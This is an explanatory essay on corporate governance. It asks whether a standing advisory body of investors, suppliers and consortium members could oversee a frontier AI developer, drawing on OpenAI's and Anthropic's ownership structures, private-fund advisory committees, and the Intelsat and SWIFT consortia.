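# Oversight of a frontier AI developer by a standing advisory body of investors, partners and consortium members

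## What a standing advisory body is and who would sit on it

A standing advisory body is a permanent committee of outside organisations that receives information from a company and advises it or, in stronger versions, must approve certain decisions before the company can carry them out. A contract or the company's charter creates it. Its members stand to gain or lose from what the company does. They may be large investors, suppliers of computing power, distributors, or members of a consortium, which is a group of organisations that jointly fund, own, use or set rules for an undertaking while remaining separate. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. As of late 2026, no such developer appears to have a complete body of this kind, so there is little direct evidence about whether one could monitor and influence a frontier developer.

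In July 2024 OpenAI announced an arrangement close to a standing advisory body when it said it would hold regular stakeholder meetings with partners and investors instead of having board observers. Microsoft had given up its seat as a non-voting observer, and Apple had dropped its plan to take a similar one. *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* (Bass, 2024) quotes OpenAI's stated purpose for the meetings: "to share progress on our mission and ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security." Another OpenAI statement, quoted in Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*, named Microsoft and Apple as strategic partners and Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures as investors.

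This promise is vague. "Regular" could mean any interval, and neither statement covers how an organisation would join or lose its place, which documents it would see, or what OpenAI would have to do if the organisation objected. Both news reports date from the announcement, so they are evidence that OpenAI planned the meetings but cannot show whether they took place. The invitation list is still useful, because a cloud supplier, a phone maker and two investment funds are roughly the kinds of organisation that any such body would include.

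### Where formal power sits in a company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect directors, who appoint and supervise the managers and can dismiss them. Votes normally come with shares, so an investor with a quarter of the stock expects about a quarter of the votes. Suppliers, lenders and customers have no part in this process and hold only the rights in their contracts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing an American company makes before it first sells shares to the public, describes a balance among its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its declared purpose of responsibly developing advanced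 AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The board of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors. Shareholders generally dislike this corporate form because it moves power from them to the board, and a public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. The board's latitude makes it easier to justify either taking advice that costs money or ignoring it.

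### Information, consultation and consent

An advisory body member's power depends on the kind of right it holds. Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. An information right entitles members to learn specified things at specified times, so the developer might have to send them its safety test results ten days before the launch. A consultation right obliges the developer to hear members before it decides, but leaves it free to launch over every objection. A consent right allows members to block the launch by withholding approval. OpenAI's stakeholder meetings, as OpenAI announced them, would not clearly create even an information right, because a company that shares its progress by choice can also stop.

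Investors and partners have held rights closer to consent at both companies. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, certain matters listed in a confidential agreement needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by holders of voting preferred shares. This was much weaker than a veto. On a board of seven, the current size of Anthropic's board, 61% means five directors, so the investors' director would have needed two allies to block a decision.

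Microsoft gained its hold over OpenAI through a commercial contract and did not need a committee. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies' 2019 partnership gave Microsoft extensive rights over OpenAI's work in exchange for computing power, and also restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital. The restriction lasted until OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

A member with a right over model releases would also have to know who decides on them. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough, though a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can halt the release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit mandate for deferring to the board on such questions (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

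### Bodies that resemble it

Members of a board of directors decide the company's business by vote and owe the company loyalty, while members of an advisory body would answer to the organisations that sent them.

A board observer attends the board's meetings and reads its papers without voting, as Microsoft did at OpenAI until July 2024. The observer attends the board's meetings alone, whereas an advisory body holds its own meetings, where members can compare what the developer has told each of them. Observers need not be investors. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, also observes the commercial company's board.

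An ethics board without stakes consists of people who neither gain nor lose by what the developer does, so they can be blunt even when their advice would delay a product. But if they resign, the developer loses little except reputation, whereas a resignation by its main chip supplier would be more serious.

Independent evaluators, some of whom work inside the developer, test models and report what they find. An advisory body could act on their findings, but the evaluators themselves take no part in the bargaining over what happens next.

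An advisory body would exist because the developer agreed to it, on terms the two sides negotiated. It would lack the legal backing of a regulator, whose powers come from law and apply whether or not the developer agrees. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, for example, California's attorney general signed a memorandum with the company which, as Stokel-Walker recounts, established that the foundation keeps its authority to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

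### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The filing made public how little the company's largest outside owners can vote on. The company has five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
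| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The partners hold Class N stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon at 14.6% of the company's stock and Google at 13.4% after the offering. Its byline includes a bot, which calls for some care, but the figures come from the final prospectus and are close to the 14.7% and 13.7% that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* derived from the earlier price range. At the valuation of about $1.4 trillion implied by the top of that range, the stakes are worth roughly $200 billion and $190 billion. Neither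 company's Class N stock carries a vote on general matters, which even a member of the public who bought one Class A share in November has.

The shares generally convert to Class A when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets the vote rather than the partner.

Both stakes may still change. Amazon kept billions of dollars in notes that it could turn into shares, and converting them all could have raised its stake to 23.8%, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. Google has less room to increase its stake, which a contract capped at 15%, according to court documents that Fortune (2026) reported on in June.

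The advisory body would not control Anthropic. The company has seven directors, three of whom are elected by the general vote, and the founders' Class F share alone decides that vote. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so if a simple majority is enough, four people decide the outcome. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options, which further reduces public investors' influence over the remaining 49.9% of the vote.

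The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, though one of the seats requires additional approval. Its trustees are close to the reverse of a strategic partner, since by design they have no financial stake but have the right to choose most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

The partners would not gain a general vote when the founders' Class F shares end, because Class N would still carry none. Once most of the founders have left and Class F is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Companies once favoured that arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because shareholders cannot replace the whole board at one election.

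Outside investors also lost the board seat they held as a group when the company listed. Before the listing, the holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Now the general vote decides all three seats outside the trust's control.

### OpenAI's investors

OpenAI is still a private company, so there is no prospectus setting out its investors' rights. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for a listing in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI states in *Our structure* that only the foundation holds the special voting and governance rights used to appoint all of the Group's directors. The foundation can also replace them, and no other shareholder elects any directors, whatever the size of its holding.

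After the October 2025 restructuring, the foundation held 26% of the Group and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors owned the remaining 47% or so, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Although Microsoft owned slightly more than the foundation, the foundation appointed the whole board.

Microsoft's share has since fallen to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not give the cause. The foundation's current share is less certain. Stokel-Walker still put it at 26% in November 2026, but that may be the figure from a year earlier, because new shares that dilute Microsoft would ordinarily dilute the foundation too.

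The foundation's financial position has grown. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the foundation's equity at about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring and said it would receive more shares once the company reached a valuation milestone (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). By the end of 2025 the equity was worth $140.2 billion and the rights to further shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation's power over the board comes from the special rights, so it would survive further dilution of the foundation's stake.

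### Who would take the seats

A stake-holding member is one whose organisation gains or loses money depending on what the developer does. Most of the obvious candidates would do so in several ways at once. Microsoft received $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue. At the end of that quarter, OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion for earlier transactions. The two companies also compete. Broadcom supplies computing equipment for Anthropic, offers financing to help pay the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock on 20 November.

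Broadcom, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion in Class N shares in a private sale that accompanied the public offering. As Zinner notes, five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of contractual commitments over the coming years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Companies that receive this money would have a strong interest, as advisers, in Anthropic continuing to grow and pay them. They might care a great deal about a catastrophic failure, which would threaten both, but they seem less likely to press for a slower training schedule.

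Other candidates have simpler positions. Apple's tie to OpenAI in 2024 was a distribution agreement that let iPhone and Mac users reach ChatGPT through Siri, so Apple was exposed to how ChatGPT behaved for its customers. Venture capital firms have little at stake besides money. According to press estimates collected by Asianet Newsable, Menlo Ventures held an Anthropic stake worth about $14 billion, and ICONIQ Capital held one worth about $17 billion.

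At least two organisations own shares in both developers. Microsoft holds 24% of OpenAI and the Anthropic shares it bought in November. Sequoia Capital is an OpenAI shareholder, according to Transformer, and has reportedly invested $3 billion in Anthropic. There may well be others, because Anthropic did not have to name investors who hold less than 5% and sold no shares in the offering. A member in this position would hear one developer's plans while owning part of its rival.

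Partners have ended up with large stakes and little formal say mostly because the developers designed it that way. Both developers wanted capital on a scale that only very large companies and funds could supply, but didn't want those investors to choose the directors. Competition regulators added to the pressure for this arrangement, because by 2024 they were already uneasy about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, and non-voting shares look less like control.

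The partners that supply Anthropic still have some power through their contracts, which govern when it can draw on their financing, which delivery milestones trigger payments, and what happens if rent goes unpaid. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. As he describes them, the rights protect each supplier's own money. They do not require Anthropic to tell a supplier how a model performed in safety tests, and they give suppliers no opportunity to question the company together.

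## How investor committees work in private funds

Large investors in private funds can question a firm together through a standing committee, an opportunity Anthropic's suppliers lack. A private fund is usually a partnership that lasts about ten years. Its manager, known as the general partner, raises money, buys companies or other assets with it and later sells them. The investors, known as limited partners, are institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and insurers. They stay out of the daily running of the fund, and in return they cannot lose more than they put in. The manager usually earns a yearly fee and 20% of the profits.

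A limited partner advisory committee (LPAC) consists of representatives of some of a fund's investors, and its main job is to judge the manager's conflicts of interest. For example, a manager who runs two funds may want one to buy a company from the other. The manager would be both buyer and seller, so someone else should check the terms. The committee decides on behalf of all the investors because asking each of them every time would be slow. About 95% of private equity funds have an LPAC, according to *LPAC by Design* (Seber, 2020), a guide for managers by a lawyer who sets up funds. This makes LPACs the most developed example of large investors advising a firm they do not run.

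### From the partnership agreement to the vote

A fund's partnership agreement creates its limited partner advisory committee (LPAC). No statute defines LPACs, according to Beaudoin and Gray's *Board Governance*, and most agreements describe them only briefly. Limited partners can lose their protection from the fund's debts if they take part in controlling the business, but the Delaware statute reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *LP Advisory Committees* lets them advise the manager and sit on a committee without losing it.

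The manager chooses the members of the limited partner advisory committee (LPAC), partly by bargaining with large investors before they commit their money. An investor can ask for a seat in a side letter, a private agreement that gives it rights beyond those in the main agreement. Seber recommends that a manager who receives 25 such requests publish a rule that gives one seat to each investor above a set commitment at the first closing, sets a higher threshold for investors who arrive later, and reserves one seat for a smaller investor. However, 47% of funds with an LPAC set no limit on its size in their agreements. LPACs at recent funds of $1 billion or more averaged nine members.

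The Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), a body of nearly 600 investing organisations, publishes standards for these committees. In the third edition of its principles, ILPA (2019) leaves the choice of members to managers but asks them to tell all investors how they chose and to stay off the committee themselves. It also wants the members to represent a cross-section of investors. The law firm Katten observes that this departs from current practice, in which the size of an investor's commitment strongly influences who is chosen.

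Before a meeting, members should receive the agenda, the papers and notice of any vote early enough to consult colleagues at their own institutions. ILPA recommends regular meetings on an agreed schedule, and wants a set percentage of members to be able to call extra ones. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, suggests at least one meeting a year. It says the manager generally proposes the agenda and chairs without a vote, whereas ILPA prefers a rotating chair with a term of one or two years. ILPA also wants members to meet without the manager before any vote.

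Each institution should have one vote, however much it has invested, and no single member should be able to veto a decision. ILPA sets the quorum at half the members. Many committees can also act without meeting if a majority sign a written consent, so a manager can collect signatures from friendly members and leave the others out. Morgan Lewis warns managers against this.

How a committee counts abstentions can decide the result of a vote. Suppose a committee has nine members, and four vote for a proposal, two vote against it and three abstain. ILPA's model partnership agreement requires a majority of all members, so the proposal fails by one vote. Seber would prefer to count only the members who vote, in which case it would pass four to two. *These Boards Are Meant to Protect PE Investors* (McElhaney, 2023) reports that some funds count an abstention as a vote in favour, which would make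 the result seven to two. Large investors sometimes abstain to avoid taking a side, but in those funds their abstentions count as support for the manager.

A committee's approval also affects investors who have no seat on it. The law firm Hirschler quotes an agreement under which any course of action the committee approves counts as approved by every partner and cannot breach any duty. An investor outside the committee who later thinks the manager sold an asset too cheaply to its own affiliate would therefore struggle to bring a claim. If the committee refuses approval, the manager may still be able to put the question to all the investors, a right that Seber advises managers to keep.

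### What the committee decides and what it only hears

Older agreements often let the manager consult the committee about conflicts of interest without having to follow its advice. Seber writes that institutional investors are no longer likely to accept this and expect the committee to have a consent right. That right covers only listed matters. On other matters, the committee receives information or has no role. How matters are divided varies between funds, but Morgan Lewis and ILPA describe a broadly similar pattern.

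| Matter | Usual role of the committee |
|---|---|
| Deals between the fund and the manager's affiliates, including its other funds | Approves or refuses |
| Exceptions to limits in the agreement, such as a cap on investment in one company | Approves or refuses |
| Extending the life of the fund | Often approves or refuses |
| How the manager values the fund's assets | Reviews the method and sometimes approves it |
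| Detailed expenses, defaults, possible lawsuits | Receives reports |
| Changes to the partnership agreement or the fund's strategy | Should usually go to all investors |
| Choosing ordinary investments and running the fund | None |

Investors do not always want more power over the fund. Some will approve a method for valuing its assets but refuse to approve the valuations themselves, because they lack the expertise and worry about liability. Committee members generally owe no fiduciary duty to the other investors, and the fund normally indemnifies them, but they might still be associated with a valuation they could not check.

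The reports can be valuable in themselves. An executive at Partners Capital, which invests on behalf of institutions, told McElhaney that a seat gives "advantaged insight" into how a manager thinks about its team, its conflicts and its succession. This helps the investor decide whether to put money into the manager's next fund, a decision that investors without a seat make with less information.

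### How well the committees perform

The best survey evidence is about who gets a seat. *The Importance of Size in Private Equity* (Da Rin and Phalippou, 2016) reports a 2009 survey emailed to 1,723 institutional investors, of whom 249, in 30 countries, gave usable answers. Half of these had at least one seat on a fund's advisory board. The share was 67% among the third of investors with the most money in private equity and 26% among the third with the least. Buyouts' *Big LPs do more thorough job vetting funds* covered a version of the survey with 272 investors, who on average had a representative on the board of one in every three funds they backed.

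These figures show that seats are common and go mainly to large investors, but not whether members do anything useful with them. Da Rin and Phalippou also found that the average investment professional was responsible for about 18 funds, so members may have little time for any one committee.

Continuation funds are a harder test for investor committees. When a fund nears the end of its life, or sometimes well before, the manager may want to keep an asset instead of selling it to an outsider. The manager then sets up and runs a new fund, which buys the asset from the old one. Investors in the old fund can take cash or move their stake into the new fund. Manager-led sales of this general kind reached about $106 billion in 2025, up from $70 billion in 2024, and Quinn Emanuel's *Continuation Funds Come of Age* attributes most of the activity to continuation funds.

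Kastiel and Nili (2024), in *The Rise of Private Equity Continuation Funds*, use an example to explain why a manager may favour such a sale even at a poor price. A fund's asset has risen from $500 million to $1 billion, and the manager sells it to a continuation fund that pays a management fee of 1% a year for five years. This brings the manager $50 million in new fees. Each dollar off the sale price reduces the manager's 20% share of the old fund's profit by only 20 cents, so the price would have to be $250 million too low before the manager lost as much as it gained in fees.

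Between 80% and 90% of the existing investors have the opposite interest, because they take the cash and want the highest price they can get. The committee is supposed to protect them.

Kastiel and Nili interviewed senior investment officers and lawyers who advise managers. The lawyers had worked on more than 85 manager-led deals in 2022, worth over $60 billion in total. Two interviewees on the investor side said that committees approve almost every conflicted deal put to them. They pointed out that the manager picks the members, who usually have money in several of its funds and want a place in the next one. One described calls on which the manager strongly hinted that it would remember who objected and how they voted.

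Two interviews cannot establish an approval rate, and Kastiel and Nili acknowledge that their sample may be biased. Even a reliable rate would be hard to interpret, because managers often show a deal to their largest investors before calling a vote, and may then drop or improve a bad one. A lawyer for managers told Kastiel and Nili about a few committees that did not consent at first, typically because the manager was reinvesting little or none of its profit from the sale. The manager usually agreed to reinvest more. So committees can get better terms, but a manager who reinvests more in the new fund also has more reason to want a low purchase price, so the concession may have helped the incoming investors more than the ones taking cash.

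Members can have the same conflict. Some reinvest in the continuation fund, which makes them buyers of an asset whose sale they are checking on behalf of the sellers. McElhaney found that most LPACs do not require members to disclose their conflicts. A pension fund investor described serving with an institution that owned part of the management firm.

Short notice and limited information weaken the committees further. According to McElhaney, a committee usually gets 30 days' notice of a continuation fund, but not every contract guarantees it and managers do not always give it. Several investors said that managers phone members one at a time before a vote and, as the investors discovered by comparing notes, tell them different things. Investors outside the committee often have only ten to twenty days to choose between cash and the new fund. One of Kastiel and Nili's interviewees described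 receiving a 200-page disclosure document for such a decision, when large investors might face two to four of them a month.

Private Equity Manager's *Should LPs be worried about LPACs?* (2014) describes some investors asking, before continuation funds became common, whether the committees merely rubber-stamped what managers wanted. When the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted a rule on private funds in 2023, it noted that the committees may lack the independence, authority and information to oversee conflicts of interest.

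Newer fund contracts give limited partner advisory committees (LPACs) more formal powers than older ones did. Nili and de Fontenay, in *Limited Partner Advisory Committees and the Governance of Private Capital*, studied 217 fund documents, including 155 partnership agreements, and scored the committees' powers in 13 areas. The score rose from 4.8 in older funds to 5.5 in newer ones. They found no matching improvement in who sits on the committees, what members can see or whom they answer to. Joseph McCahery, who reviewed the work in ECGI's *LPACs are gaining authority but not accountability*, cautions that all the documents came from one large investor and that part of the rise may reflect more detailed drafting. Even so, if committees approve more matters without better information, the main effect could be to give managers more protection from claims.

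LPACs have also had clear successes. Steven Burrill, founder of the venture capital firm Burrill Capital Management, spent years taking money from one of his funds to pay personal and business expenses. By August 2013 the fund's LPAC had learned of this from audited financial statements, and it used a power in the fund's documents to remove him and his team. The members had information that did not depend on Burrill's account and the power to act on it, and some of the missing money was their own. But the committee acted only after years of theft, which is much easier to condemn than a price that might be 10% too low.

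Members also speak more freely when the manager needs their money. In 2020 and 2021 investors competed for places in popular funds, and some members were afraid to vote no. By late 2023 managers found it harder to raise money, and McElhaney reports that investors had become more candid and were asking for private sessions and lists of committee members. A frontier developer with more offers of capital than it can accept would more closely resemble the popular funds of 2021.

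ILPA has responded mostly by asking managers to give investors more time and better information. Its *Continuation Funds* (2023) recommended giving investors at least 30 calendar days, or 20 business days, to choose between cash and the new fund. In January 2026 it published a standard template for disclosures to investors and LPAC members. Mayer Brown's *Building a Defensible Process* (2026) describes the template as covering valuation, conflicts and the manager's own earnings from the deal. A draft open for comment until 5 August 2026 would give investors 30 business days to choose and ask for both competing bids and an independent valuation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *ILPA Proposes Updates for Continuation Fund Guidance*. Mercer Capital adds that committee members would get at least ten business days to review the documents, live meetings instead of written consents, and the option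 of hiring their own advisers. ILPA cannot compel managers to follow these recommendations, and managers could still choose the committee members.

### A computing contract with an investor

The closest equivalent at an AI developer is a large purchase from one of its own shareholders. Suppose a developer plans to spend $50 billion over five years on computing from a cloud company that owns 14% of its stock. If the price is 2% too high, the cloud company receives an extra $1 billion. If the overpayment reduces the developer's value by the same amount, the cloud company loses about $140 million on its shares, for a net gain of about $860 million at the other shareholders' expense.

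The developer's advisory body has seven members: the cloud company, a rival cloud company, a chip maker, a bank, a phone maker that distributes the developer's models, and two venture capital funds. A mandate adapted from LPAC practice might read as follows.

1. The developer may not sign a contract for computing, chips or related financing worth more than $1 billion with an organisation that owns more than 5% of its stock unless the committee approves. Linked contracts count as one, and later changes to price, quantity or length need fresh approval.
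2. At least ten business days before the meeting, the developer sends every voting member the same papers: the draft contract, competing offers or an independent estimate of the price, any linked loan or share purchase, and the cost of ending the contract early.
3. A member abstains if it, or a company in its group, would be a party to the contract, supply or finance it, or compete for the same business. Members who abstain do not see the price terms or attend the private session.
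4. Voting members may hire technical and legal advisers for this decision at the developer's expense.
5. The voting members meet without the developer. Each has one vote, at least three must take part, and approval needs a majority of all those entitled to vote. Silence does not count as consent.

The $1 billion threshold keeps routine purchases away from the committee. It follows advice to managers from Seber, who objects that ILPA's model agreement would send every conflict to the committee, however small.

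The cloud company would have to abstain. So would its rival, which would benefit if the deal collapsed and should not see a competitor's prices. The chip maker would abstain if its chips were going into the data centres, and the bank would abstain if it was lending money to build them. If all four abstained, only the phone maker and the two venture funds could vote. ILPA's usual quorum is half the full committee, which here means four members, so those three could not hold a vote. For this reason, the mandate bases the quorum only on members entitled to vote.

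Abstentions on this scale would be a serious problem at a real developer. If a committee were drawn from the seven companies that bought Anthropic's Class N shares alongside its public offering, it might have only two members left to judge a computing contract, because the other five are suppliers. ILPA encourages managers to include investors who are unlikely to have conflicts. A developer would need to do this from the start, probably by giving several seats to pension funds or other investors that sell it nothing.

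However, those investors would know little about the price of computing, and most of the members who did know would be abstaining. Fund committees have a milder version of this problem. A commentary on Private Funds CFO's *Fees and Expenses Survey 2020* (2020) explains that managers routinely ask LPACs to approve fees paid to the managers' own affiliates and give them evidence of the market rate, but that members often do not know the market well enough to assess this evidence. The right to hire advisers therefore matters more here than most of the voting rules.

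Approval would mean that the members without a stake in the contract had seen the listed papers and found the terms acceptable despite the conflict. Members who had signed the mandate would give up any later complaint about that conflict, provided the developer had disclosed every material fact in good time. Hirschler recommends a similar condition for funds. The approval could not by itself bind the developer's public shareholders because, unlike investors in a fund, they have not signed a partnership agreement that accepts the committee's authority.

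If the committee refused, the developer could renegotiate, find another supplier or abandon the purchase. The members would have ruled only on the contract, and the developer would still decide whether it was wise to train a much larger model with the computing power.

### Why a dangerous model is a different problem

If the developer pays too much in a computing contract, someone on the committee loses money. The members therefore have a reason to check the price, and they can compare it with competing offers. A model that is dangerous to outsiders does not set the developer's interests against those of its investors in this way.

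Suppose a new model would sell well but would also help some users break into hospital computer systems. The developer and its shareholders would gain from its release, the cloud company would sell more computing, and the phone maker would have a better product. The hospitals and their patients have no seat on the advisory body. Requiring members with a financial interest to abstain would not help, because every member would profit from the release and a strict rule would leave nobody to vote.

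The members would still have some reason for caution, since a disaster could bring lawsuits, new regulation and a fall in the share price. But this would make them cautious only about losses they would bear themselves. Suppose the release is worth $2 billion to the members and is expected to do $10 billion of damage, of which they would bear $1 billion through lawsuits and lost business. A committee that considered only its members' money would approve it.

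LPACs sometimes discuss harm to outsiders. ILPA's list of matters for the committee includes serious environmental, social and governance incidents, which would cover a factory leak or abuse of workers at a company the fund owns. But ILPA asks the committee only to review these incidents and doesn't give it the power to stop their causes. Even with an effective consent right, the members would have no benchmark equivalent to the market price. A safety test might show how often a model helps with an attack, but the members would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

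In a fund, the investors most like outsiders such as hospitals are those who have no committee seat and want to sell while some committee members are buying. Kastiel and Nili's interviewees doubted that committees protect even these investors, who, unlike the outsiders, signed the fund agreement and can choose whether to take the cash. Seber notes that fund agreements typically entitle each committee member to consider only the interests of the investor it represents. A developer that copied this clause would allow its advisers to ignore the hospitals' interests.

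## How consortium members share votes and oversee one another

Members of a consortium usually depend on what they own or oversee together, because they send telephone calls through it, route payments over it or share its reputation. A failure harms them beyond the loss of the money they put in, so they have a stronger reason to keep watch than investors in a private fund, who rarely depend on the companies the fund owns. Consortia have organized oversight in very different ways. The satellite consortium Intelsat gave its members votes according to how much they used the system. Central banks oversee the payment-message network SWIFT without any votes, and American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants.

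### Intelsat: votes according to use

The United States, a group of European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a single global communications satellite system. Each country took part through a signatory, either the government itself or a telecommunications body it had named. The American signatory was Comsat, a private company Congress had set up two years earlier. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that members put in capital and paid to use the satellites. In exchange, they received the service, a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions and technical data.

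The founding terms in *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (FCDO, 1966) gave each signatory a quota that fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. A quota of 1.5% brought a seat on the governing committee, and smaller members could pool their quotas to reach it. The committee had far more authority than an advisory body would, because it was responsible for designing, building and running the satellites. Comsat managed the work under the committee's instructions, and a majority that disliked how Comsat did so could order a change.

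Comsat's majority was a problem because Comsat was also the manager. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1% at the start and says it could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, which would cut 60.1% to 49.9%. A starting share of 61% would fall to 50.6%, so 61% is probably correct. Either way, Comsat began with enough votes to decide ordinary matters alone.

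Fourteen matters needed wider support, including budgets, major contracts, the rates users paid and Comsat's own fee as manager. A proposal on any of these needed at least 12.5 votes beyond those of Comsat, the largest member. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 votes between them, so Comsat also needed some of the Europeans. For certain decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes if the Europeans held out for sixty days, and Comsat could then go ahead with the support of the other three. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch by two months, but they could block Comsat's fee indefinitely. Comsat could still vote on that fee, whereas a well-run fund committee would have required a member in its position to abstain.

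Members shared an estimated $200 million of spending. If the total was going to pass $300 million, the agreement also required all the signatories to meet before the committee could decide on the extra money. A developer could copy this by convening its advisers whenever the planned cost of a training run passed an agreed sum.

The other founders accepted American dominance partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. The permanent treaty came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The treaty, whose rules for the board are reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, set up a new Board of Governors that met at least four times a year. About twenty governors represented the larger investors, alone or in groups. Up to five more could represent regional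 groups of at least five members, regardless of how little those members had invested.

A governor's votes were based on the part of a member's investment share that reflected its use of the satellites, mainly for international traffic. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the others split any excess equally. If there were 25 governors and the United States had earned 52%, it would lose 12 percentage points and each of the other 24 would gain half a point. This would double the vote of a governor who had started with 0.5%.

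A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could always block a proposal under the first rule. But 22 of the 25 governors could still pass it under the second, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal.

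Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached worldwide coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Competition later weakened its near-monopoly, and it became a private company in 2001. Forethought reports that the interim committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The rules may have led members to bargain until everyone agreed, or the Europeans may rarely have thought it worth fighting. Either way, Intelsat's record is much stronger evidence that a consortium with weighted votes can build something than that its members can catch a manager's mistakes.

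### Why voting weight is not voting power

A member can hold many votes and still have no influence on the result. The American lawyer John Banzhaf made this point in 1965 about the county board of Nassau, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A proposal needed 58 of the 115 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it, and it could not pass without two of them, so the other three members had no power, including the one with 21 votes.

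The Banzhaf index measures each member's voting power. In a combination of members that could win a vote, a member's vote is decisive if the member's withdrawal would make the combination lose. A member's index is the number of winning combinations in which its vote is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

Suppose members A, B and C have 45, 45 and 10 votes, and a simple majority wins. Any two members can win together, and both of their votes are then decisive. When all three agree, no vote is decisive, because any two would have been enough. Each member casts two of the six decisive votes, so each has an index of one third, although C has less than a quarter of A's votes. If the threshold rises to 60%, every winning combination must include both A and B, because C has only 55 votes together with either of them. C's index falls to zero. The higher threshold would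 leave C, the only small member, with no influence on the decision, even though it sounds like protection for small members.

The same thing could easily happen on an advisory body for Anthropic. Suppose its members were Amazon, Google and the venture capital firms ICONIQ and Menlo Ventures, each with votes in proportion to its stake in the company. The sizes of the two smaller stakes are approximate, because they come from press estimates and a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

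| Member | Stake in Anthropic | Share of the body's votes | Banzhaf index under simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | 48% | 50% |
| Google | 13.4% | 44% | 17% |
| ICONIQ | 1.2% | 4% | 17% |
| Menlo Ventures | 1.0% | 3% | 17% |

Amazon could win a vote with the support of any one of the other three, who could defeat it only by voting together. Google would have the same power as Menlo Ventures, whose stake is less than a tenth the size of Google's. If Amazon converted all its notes and raised its stake to 23.8%, it would have a majority alone and the other three would have no power.

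The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but two chip suppliers might nearly always vote together. It also ignores the influence members gain through argument or by knowing more than the others. Still, anyone drafting the rules of an advisory body should run this calculation before settling the voting weights, and again whenever a large member's stake changes.

### Central banks and SWIFT: oversight by persuasion

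SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. Its users own it and elect its board. It doesn't take deposits or move money, so most rules for banks and payment systems don't apply to it. But payments across much of the world would stop if it failed.

The central banks of the Group of Ten, a group of large economies, jointly oversee SWIFT. The National Bank of Belgium takes the lead because SWIFT has its headquarters there. A small group of central banks deals with SWIFT's board and managers, and a technical group does the detailed checking. Since 2012 a wider forum has also included the central banks of countries such as China and India. The overseers see much more than a typical fund committee does. They read SWIFT's board papers, security audits and incident reports, and they question its managers and auditors.

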